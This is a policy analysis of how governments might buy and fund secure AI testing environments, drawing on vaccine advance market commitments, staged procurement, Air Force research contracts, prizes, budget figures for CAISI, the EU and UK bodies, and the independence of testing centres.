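Some people think companies left to themselves will spend too little on safety because competition pushes them to hurry, but that strict rules written now could lock in the wrong requirements and drive developers abroad. They think governments should prepare to regulate by collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, writing definitions that officials can update quickly, and building the capacity to test models before release.

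The argument depends mostly on the fifth assumption. If a government could hire a team and build a secure facility in a month, it could wait until it was certain it needed them. Because this takes longer, a government that waits for certainty will have neither when it needs to act.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they conclude that virtually anything that improves the odds, even marginally, is worth its cost. That would justify a second or third testing centre as readily as the first, and it doesn't help a finance ministry choose between them. They also expect the burden on companies to be negligible. A government building adds almost no burden, but mandatory testing takes up engineers' time and puts model weights at some risk.

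Supporters' better argument is that testing capacity is useful whoever turns out to be right about AI's risks. A testing centre might find that a feared model is harmless, and a government that wanted to avoid regulating would then have evidence for its decision. An agency with an expensive, half-idle facility may, however, look for reasons to use it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a five-year authorisation with an independent review after three years, which would at least give legislators a date to shrink or close the centre.

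### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a specification. It is a form of pull funding, which pays for a result once it exists, whereas push funding pays for the development work whether or not it succeeds.

The pilot for this idea funded vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, opened the programme in 2009. Firms competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose, and each received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the doses it promised. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, out of a projected need of 200 million, and so each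 secured 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi paid this as a subsidy on the early doses.

By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the eligible countries. Kremer and two colleagues, who helped design the programme, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those children would have had it anyway. Their nearest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, which they estimate meant 67 million more children were immunised. This is weak evidence because it compares only two vaccines, and their coverage could differ for other reasons.

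Its critics tell a different story. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders, makes four main complaints:

- The programme did not speed up research, because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000.
- Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the money.
- Gavi's advisers set the price without knowing what the vaccine cost to make.
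- The firms expanded only as far as their contracts required. Shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

MSF accepts that the programme increased supply, and Kremer and colleagues accept that the vaccine was already close to market and that the money therefore mostly paid for factories. They disagree more about the price. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much, because the firms may refuse and children then go without the vaccine. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk of refusal, although they note that this figure depends heavily on what donors would have done with the savings. They also concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying the vaccine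 at $2.90.

The same reasoning applies to a testing environment. In the earlier example, guaranteeing £12 million instead of £14.3 million would save the public about £1.6 million on average, but could leave the public without the environment.

### How the terms change what a firm builds

Small changes in the contract can make a commitment ineffective. Kremer and colleagues show that a simple subsidy per dose gives a single supplier no reason to build a bigger factory if the unspent fund earns interest, because the firm eventually collects all the money and a bigger factory only speeds up the payments. It works better to tie each firm's share to the capacity it promises, as the pneumococcal programme did. A regulator should likewise pay for an environment that can handle, say, 50 audits a year, and not just subsidise each audit.

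The buyer must also be unable to take the money back. Otherwise it will treat every payment as a loss and bargain accordingly, leaving the supplier no better off. In the model, the fund is therefore held in an escrow account and cannot be used for anything else. The timing of funding matters too. COVAX, which bought Covid-19 vaccines for poor countries on a plan modelled partly on the pneumococcal programme, delivered about 1.2 billion of its planned 2 billion doses, partly because funding came late, according to *I Think From the Beginning the Ambitions Were Compromised* (2025).

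When nobody has invented a product yet, the specification is the weak point, because a firm might meet it with something useless. Kremer and colleagues suggest making the eventual users pay a small part of the price. Suppose a useful product costs £40 million to develop and would bring in £30 million without a fund, while a useless product that meets the specification costs nothing. Donors set aside £24 million, and the supplier expects to get half of it in bargaining.

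| Firm's profit | No payment by users | Small payment by users |
|---|---|---|
| Useful product | 30 + 12 − 40 = £2 million | £2 million |
| Useless product | £12 million | Nothing, because users refuse it |

If users pay nothing, the firm earns more by making a useless product. The funder can't be trusted to reject that product, because the money is already committed and the funder gains by agreeing to split it with the firm. Users who have to pay even a little will refuse a useless product, so the firm then earns more by making a useful one.

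For testing environments, this means separating the main funder from the users. A finance ministry could provide the fund, and the financial, medical and data protection regulators could each pay a modest fee per audit from their own budgets. If none of these regulators wanted to use the environment, the supplier would receive no payment.

Britain is already applying the instrument to AI, though not to testing. The UK government's June 2026 paper *A decisive shift to power British AI* commits £150 million to buying new chips for running AI models, provided they outperform the best existing ones. DSIT, the technology ministry, planned to award the contracts that summer. Chips that firms can sell within months are close to market, so the pneumococcal experience suggests that the money will do more to expand production than to encourage invention. Chips are also easier to specify than security,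 because anyone can time a chip on a standard task, whereas no such task proves that an environment will contain an agent more capable than today's.

### Buying research in stages

In pre-commercial procurement, a public body deals with that uncertainty by buying development work before anyone commits to a final product. According to the European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement*, the buyer pays several competing suppliers to design a solution, then fewer of them to build prototypes, and fewer still to develop and test a small number of finished products. Suppliers keep the intellectual property, while the buyer keeps some rights to use and license it. The buyer holds a separate competition for any large purchase.

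In one of these projects, hospitals in five countries wanted a system to monitor intensive care patients remotely. They started with five suppliers in June 2015. By November 2016 they had three working systems, and hospitals then used all three.

*Update on results from completed and ongoing … Pre-Commercial Procurements* (Bos, 2024) reports that the largest contracts in EU-funded projects were €180,000 per supplier in the first phase, €900,000 in the second and €2.7 million in the third. Funding five suppliers in the first phase, three in the second and two in the third at these maximums would cost €9 million, which happens to equal the largest project on record. Taking a single supplier through all three phases would cost €3.8 million. The extra €5.2 million pays for competition and some insurance against a design failing. If one finished design has a 60 per cent chance of working, two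 have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one that works, as long as they don't share a flaw.

Bos, a Commission official, also reports a 2019 survey of 11 completed projects, to which nearly all the suppliers and buyers replied. Of the suppliers that reached the last phase, 86 per cent had put at least part of their solution on sale, compared with 30 per cent of those that stopped after the first. Small and medium-sized firms received 61.5 per cent of total contract value, roughly double their usual share of public procurement. The EU projects had put in €37.4 million, and suppliers had raised a further €171.5 million from investors and grants.

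These figures have no comparison group. The buyers kept the most promising suppliers at each phase, so the survivors would probably have sold more in any case, and good firms can raise money without public help.

Buyers in only six of the 11 projects had put the results to use. Buyers in the other five were waiting for technical standards, certification, clinical trials or another system. Staged research contracts can produce a working prototype, but the supplier still faces the uncertainty about future rules that kept it from investing in the first place. A regulator could pair these contracts with a guarantee that takes effect if a prototype passes its tests.

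The amounts are also too small to fund a £100 million facility. They are better suited to funding its components, such as software that limits an agent's payments, tamper-evident logs, or protection for a model spread over many processors.

### Letting firms propose the solution

The US Air Force has run something close to an experiment on how tightly to specify research. It gives small firms contracts under the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. Its conventional competitions have very narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

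*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared winners with losers in both. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the cut-off. Firms just above and just below the cut-off were much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. This is better evidence than any study of financial sandboxes provides. The main sample has 2,283 firms that had never won such an award before.

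| Effect of winning on the chance of | Open competition | Conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside the scheme | +11.4 points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Repeated awards from the same scheme | No effect | Increase |

The open awards did better although they were smaller, with a first stage of about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional awards. They attracted younger firms with fewer military contracts, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because open awards also helped firms that had applied to conventional competitions before. Among conventional topics, the less specific ones led to more patents. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, but the method leaves little room for bias.

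A regulator can't be quite so open, because it knows it needs an environment that an agent can't leave. It can still specify the result and let firms decide how to achieve it. For example, it could require that no data gets out while a team of specialists spends a month trying to extract some.

The Air Force also has an advantage that AI regulators lack. Howell and colleagues think open awards work partly because they can lead to much larger military contracts, and because many winners adapt products they already sell to private customers. Isolation software has private customers because AI developers need it too, but a facility for examining other companies' weights has hardly any. Sovereign AI, a UK government programme, has up to £100 million for research contracts with AI companies and presents the government as an early customer. The UK government lists cyber and national security among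 the aims of the programme's first competitions, so testing tools might fit.

### Prizes

A prize goes to whoever first meets a published test. The government doesn't have to choose a supplier or pay for failures, but entrants have to finance their own work and will consider how likely they are to win. If five equally good teams would each spend £2 million, the prize has to be at least £10 million for all five to be willing to enter.

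The main weakness of prizes, according to Kremer and colleagues, is that a winner may satisfy the letter of the rules with a product that doesn't meet users' needs. This is a serious problem for security, because an environment could withstand every published attack and fail against the next one. A prize for breaking out of an environment makes more sense than a prize for building one, because a successful escape is easy to verify and shows the builder what to fix. Contestants should use a harmless program on a copy of the environment that contains no real weights or records.

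| Instrument | When the government pays | Main strength | Main weakness | Suitable use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | When users take a product that meets the specification | Firms invest before demand is certain | Someone has to write the specification early | Capacity of a kind that already works, such as enclaves |
| Pre-commercial procurement | At each phase | The buyer can compare designs and stop | Nobody may buy the result | Isolation and logging tools |
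| Open research contract | At the start, in small amounts | Finds firms and ideas the buyer didn't know about | Needs a large customer to follow | Tools that developers would buy too |
| Prize | When someone passes the test | No payment for failure | Winners may meet the rules and not the need | Finding ways out of an environment |

### Paying for the wrong thing

The strongest reason for caution is that a government might pay for an environment that suits outdated models. Staged contracts reduce this risk, but they add delay.

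Suppose a £100 million facility has a 40 per cent chance of turning out useless because its specification was wrong. A first stage of design and prototypes costs £10 million of the total, takes a year and reveals the mistake. By stopping there when necessary, the government avoids wasting £90 million in 40 per cent of cases, a saving of £36 million on average. But in the other 60 per cent it goes a year without a facility that would have worked. With q still at 10 per cent, that costs 0.6 × 0.1 × L. If L is £500 million, the delay costs £30 million and staging is slightly better. Above £600 million, the government does better to build the whole thing at once and accept the risk. (Interest and obsolescence, left out here, favour staging a little more.)

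The people most worried about AI should therefore be the least attached to careful staging, at least for a facility they think will probably work. They can still limit the damage by specifying results instead of equipment and leaving the computers until last.

### Depending on one supplier

The supplier that builds the first environment knows it better than anyone else, so the regulator may find it hard to switch to another supplier. The FCA already relies on very few companies for its AI programmes. Winning one of the Air Force's conventional contracts made a firm more likely to win another of the same kind, but there was no sign that it led the firm to produce more new technology.

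Open interfaces let a regulator replace the logging software without replacing everything that connects to it. The US Army wants the same for its next infantry fighting vehicle, so that it can swap guns, engines and software separately. The regulator's contract has to require open interfaces from the start and give the regulator the right to let another firm maintain the system.

Using several suppliers also helps, but it has less obvious drawbacks. Kremer and colleagues warn that, for a product that is still far off, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first. The pneumococcal programme did hold money back. Doctors Without Borders' *Gavi to release funds from pneumonia vaccine subsidy* (2020) reports that the Serum Institute of India, which had a cheaper vaccine, received $75 million of the remaining $262 million in 2020. That was ten years after the first contracts.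 In a secure facility, each extra supplier also means more people who know how the defences work.

A reasonable compromise would be two or three suppliers during development and one or two for the finished facility. The regulator could keep the losing design and a licence to use it, in case the winner fails or raises its price.

### Suppliers who shape the specification

Companies with a product nearly ready have the most to gain from lobbying. Kremer and colleagues expect these companies to press for specifications that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. Kremer and colleagues also expect officials to take less care over cost once money is set aside for one purpose, because nobody can spend the savings on anything else. Politicians who want a quick success may favour the same companies, since a more distant goal brings results only after they have left office.

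Their remedy is to have several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money. A government could ask one team to propose an enclave for large models, another an isolated facility, and a third a set of realistic replicas of banks and hospitals, then fund the team that made the best case. Each team would then have a reason to point out when another's specification seemed to describe one company's product.

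The problem is worse for AI than it was for vaccines, because some of the companies best able to build a testing environment would have their own models tested in it. GSK had an interest in the price of its vaccine but did not gain if the vaccine failed to work, whereas an AI developer might gain from a testing environment that failed to find faults. Regulators need engineering advice from developers, and could accept it in published form under the developer's name. They should then leave the specification and the acceptance tests to people whose employers will never have a model tested in the environment.

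## Budgets and contracts for government AI testing

Guarantees, staged contracts and prizes need a public budget, and the budgets for testing AI are small. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 staff. The UK spends about eight times as much on its AI Security Institute as the US spends on CAISI, but even that might not pay for the most ambitious kind of secure facility.

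### The American budget

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The agreement behind the 2026 budget set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less. In April, members of the House of Representatives asked for more money for NIST's AI work in 2027 (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

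The president has asked for more too. NIST's budget submission for 2027 would add $16 million to a base of $11 million, giving CAISI $27 million. Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), put the total at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, apparently because they count from the 2026 budget before adjustments for pay and prices. But the request would shrink NIST as a whole, cutting its laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House draft would give them slightly less.

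A separate bill would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money in another law, because an authorisation only permits spending.

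Congress has not passed that law for 2027. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate's spending committee published drafts covering NIST on 12 November and that the deadline for a decision is 11 December. CAISI therefore still does not know its budget two months into the fiscal year.

NIST's submission shows how it would spend the extra $16 million:

| Use | Amount | Share |
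|---|---|---|
| Research contracts and other services | $5.7 million | 35% |
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million | 32% |
| Equipment, maintenance and supplies | $2.4 million | 15% |
| Communications and utilities | $1.9 million | 12% |
| Grants, travel and other items | $0.9 million | 6% |

The pay would cover 34 new posts, but NIST expects to fill them for only about three-quarters of the first year. Filled for a full year, the posts would cost about $6.8 million. Most of the scientists would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times that, so CAISI may struggle to fill the posts even if it gets the funding.

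In return, NIST promises to publish eight evaluations of advanced models in 2027, compared with four if it doesn't get the money, or $4 million for each additional report. By 2029 it expects to publish twelve a year with the money and five without it, or $2.3 million for each additional report. Both figures are far above the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a limited audit. The comparison shows that a budget of this size buys few public results, but it is unfair to CAISI, which would also use the money for research and for tests it never publishes.

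The US spends more than the $10 million on testing AI. Executive Order 14409 gives the classified tests to national security agencies, which don't publish what they spend on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as focused mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so its tests wouldn't help applicants refused by the loan agent.

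### Europe's evaluators and test sites

In July 2026, days before the EU's AI Office gained its powers over advanced models, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use those powers had 36 people. At NIST's average cost per post, about $200,000 with benefits, a staff of that size would cost roughly $7 million a year, though European pay differs. The unit is closer in size to CAISI than to a large regulator.

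The unit can hire contractors. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to provide technical assistance with AI safety. Subjects included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. This is a sensible way to get specialists quickly, but it risks a conflict of interest like the one in the FCA's arrangement with Advai, because contractors may also want to sell to developers. The Commission could reduce this risk by requiring contractors to disclose their clients and barring them from evaluating any developer that had recently paid them.

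Much more European money goes to the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try AI products in realistic conditions. Four networks cover farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. A company might bring a weeding robot to a working farm or test diagnostic software with a hospital. The Commission and the participating countries share the cost of more than €220 million over five years, or about €11 million a year for each network.

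These facilities solve part of the realism problem because they test AI in real conditions, such as on working farms. They could also partner with national sandboxes that have lawyers but no testing environment. But they serve companies that want to improve their products, so a company with something to hide can avoid them. None of the four networks covers finance, so they couldn't test the loan agent. The Commission also didn't set them up to contain an agent that tries to escape or to guard the weights of a leading model.

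### The UK's institute

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute. That implies a UK budget of about $80 million, or £60 million.

The comparison probably understates the difference, because the institute also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million. The institute shares it with university researchers, so only part of that cost belongs in a budget for testing AI. Because many people need to connect to shared academic machines, they are a poor place for the most dangerous tests or for a developer's most valuable weights.

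The UK government has put much less into the private firms that might do routine audits. In 2025 it announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for the people who buy, use or regulate them. That is about two months of the institute's budget. If regulators eventually require audits of thousands of ordinary systems like the loan agent, a few dozen government experts won't be able to do them all, and the low funding for private auditors will become a problem.

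### What one secure facility would cost

Obernolte was right that nobody knows the correct budget, but a rough estimate is possible. The low estimate below is for a modest facility that rents its computers and occupies a building the government already owns. The high estimate is for a dedicated national facility that can test several leading models at once.

The computing lines are based on the audit described earlier, which used 273 GPUs to run 21 copies of a very large model. If each run takes eight hours, 3,000 runs would take 48 days on those GPUs. A facility could therefore complete seven such tests a year, close to the eight evaluations that NIST promises for 2027. With 1,000 GPUs, it could run 76 copies and complete about 27 tests a year. Both cases add 20 per cent for monitoring, which is OpenAI's rough figure for its own systems.

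| Yearly cost | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $6.8 million | $24.0 million | Low: 34 posts at NIST's pay and benefits. High: 80 posts at an assumed $300,000 each |
| Computing | $8.6 million | $42.0 million | Low: 273 GPUs all year at an assumed $3 an hour. High: 1,000 at an assumed $4 an hour for isolated machines |
| Secure premises | $3.0 million | $12.4 million | Low: NIST's $1.9 million for communications and utilities, plus an assumed $1.1 million for guards and alterations. High: an assumed $100 million building paid off over 20 years at 4 per cent, plus $5 million to run it |
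| Security testing | $0.5 million | $4.0 million | Low: five specialists trying to break in or out for 20 days, twice a year, at an assumed $2,500 a day each. High: a permanent team of ten at an assumed $400,000 each |
| Test development | $3.0 million | $15.0 million | Low: NIST's planned increase in research contracts. High: an assumed $3 million for each of five subjects |
| Total | $21.9 million | $97.4 million | |

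Both totals depend heavily on the assumed prices. If isolated GPUs cost $6 an hour instead of $3, the low total rises to about $30 million. Neither total includes legal costs or compensation for a developer whose weights leak, and a single leak could cost more than the facility. The high total falls within the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of $67 million to $155 million a year for running a much larger version of CAISI. This mildly supports the high total, although the estimate is for a centre with wider duties.

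| Budget | Per year | Share of low case | Share of high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 46% | 10% |
| House bill | $20 million | 91% | 21% |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 123% | 28% |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 365% | 82% |
| Withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 457% | 103% |

CAISI could not have run even the modest facility on its 2026 budget. The president's request would cover it, but would leave only about $5 million for the centre's other work, including standards and research. The UK institute is in a better position than its 82 per cent figure indicates, because it gets at least some of its computing from outside its budget. Without computing, the high case costs $55 million.

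Computing is the largest expense in both cases, which helps explain why regulators accept computing resources from companies. A facility in the low case could save $8.6 million, about two-fifths of its cost, by testing every model on the developer's machines, but this would put its test questions and logs at some risk.

### Taxes, fees, levies and gifts

A government can pay for a facility in several ways:

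| Source | Real case | Adequacy | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | UK AI Security Institute | Good if politicians care | Varies widely | From developers, but not from politicians |
| Fees for a service | US Patent and Trademark Office | Good if firms must apply | Slow to set up | At risk if the office needs repeat business |
| Levy on an industry | EU charge on large online platforms | Potentially very good | Slow, and open to lawsuits | Good if the law fixes the formula |
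| Donated computing | FCA's Supercharged Sandbox | Covers one large cost | Fast | Weak |
| Philanthropy | METR | Enough for a small team | Fast | Depends on the donors |

Public funding can arrive quickly. The UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and had turned it into the AI Safety Institute by November. In Washington, members of the science committee agreed that $20 million was too little but postponed changing the amount.

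Fees can fund a large agency. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* gives the patent office $5.16 billion, all of it offset by fees. Inventors pay because they can't get a patent anywhere else. The US tests for advanced models are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), and a developer that can decline a free test is even more likely to decline an expensive one. The patent office also earns renewal fees on the patents it grants, which gives it a financial reason to grant them. A testing centre that charged for certificates would have a similar reason to issue them.

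A levy avoids this because companies owe it whether or not they ask for a test. The EU already charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, with a cap of 0.05 per cent of each company's worldwide profit. Meta and TikTok sued over the charge, and in 2025 an EU court agreed that the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The formula would also work poorly for AI, because a company with no profit pays nothing, and a developer can spend heavily on computing and build very capable models for years without making a profit. A levy on revenue or on computing used for training would be more reliable. If the developers covered had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would pay for the high case.

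Donated computing is quick to arrange because it needs no new law, but the donor can stop giving. The US has begun to replace some of it in research. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing and data, started as a pilot in 2024 with contributions from companies and federal agencies. The House has since passed a bill with $30 million for it, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. That is more than three times the computing budget in the low case, so the cost of independent computing for a modest facility is well within what legislators already accept.

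METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, relies mainly on donations. It doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Charities like this can hire quickly and try methods that a government would take a year to approve. But they can't compel developers to cooperate, and a wealthy donor may own shares in an AI company. These charities are probably most useful for inventing tests that public bodies then adopt.

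It would be reasonable to open a facility with tax money and run it with a levy, and to write the formula into law so that neither the developers nor the finance ministry can renegotiate it after an unwelcome result. This would not settle who controls the facility.

### Who CAISSI answers to

Congress funds CAISI, so no developer can cut its budget. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and officials began to move it towards White House control.

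In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November, ABC News reported, citing two former government officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. These accounts all rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

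Other facts about the centre are less disputed. Its director lost the job in April, within days of getting it, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress started asking why in August.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result. It is also unclear whether the White House had anything to do with the centre stopping publication, since the loss of two directors in a few months might explain it.

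But outsiders can't tell, which is a serious problem for a testing centre. If CAISI now announced that a popular model was safe, a sceptic could reasonably ask who had approved the announcement. Public money protected the centre from one kind of pressure but left it open to another. Nobody has written down the line of authority, so Congress can't easily supervise it, which makes the problem worse.

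More money would not fix this, and could make control of the centre more attractive. Obernolte's bill would at least give the centre a basis in law, and Congress could add two rules to it at almost no cost. The first would require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, unless a named official explained in writing which part had to stay secret. The second would require a record of any change to a report requested by someone outside the centre.

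### Research centres as assessors

The government could also give the testing to people whose jobs depend less directly on the White House or the developers. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are private, mostly nonprofit organisations that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The proposal's four candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

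The proposal responds to a weakness in executive order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for deciding which models need testing before release and rules on whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The proposal would have a research centre check the evidence, while government agencies kept the final decision. It is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. Cloud companies usually hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, but the research centres would not depend on developers' money because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work.

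The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would take time and resources but calls the cost "manageable", because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This is only partly convincing, since a research centre would still have to pay for computing and its staff's time, and its experts already have other work. In the estimate above, secure premises account for about 14 per cent of the low case and 13 per cent of the high one. If premises were the only saving, using one of these centres would cut the low case from $21.9 million to $18.9 million.

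The bigger saving is time, because Lincoln Laboratory already has guards and vetted engineers, while construction of a new secure core for CAISI would not begin for 12 to 18 months under the Federation's earlier plan.

There are good objections to the plan. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for much of their work, so an assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's standard was wrong. Two organisations would have to share the government's testing time of up to 30 days. Much of the work would be classified, so the public would learn little more than it does now. Experience with military software doesn't guarantee that a centre can examine the internals of a model with a trillion parameters.

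A different sponsor would answer the objection about the Defense Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would place the research centre under the Commerce Department. According to the proposal, such a centre combines a private organisation's flexibility with a public mission, which would help it hire. It could also study civilian questions such as discrimination in lending, which a defence laboratory has little reason to take on. But setting up a new laboratory would take longer than contracting with an existing one, and its sponsor would be the same department that let CAISI's staff drift towards the White House.

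The government could test the idea cheaply before choosing by asking two of the named centres to repeat a CAISSI evaluation of a model already on sale, without showing them the original result. If their results matched CAISSI's and each other's, that would be some evidence that the method works. If the results differed, the government would learn this before relying on any of them to decide whether a new model was safe to release. The centres' invoices would also replace several of the assumptions in the cost estimate.
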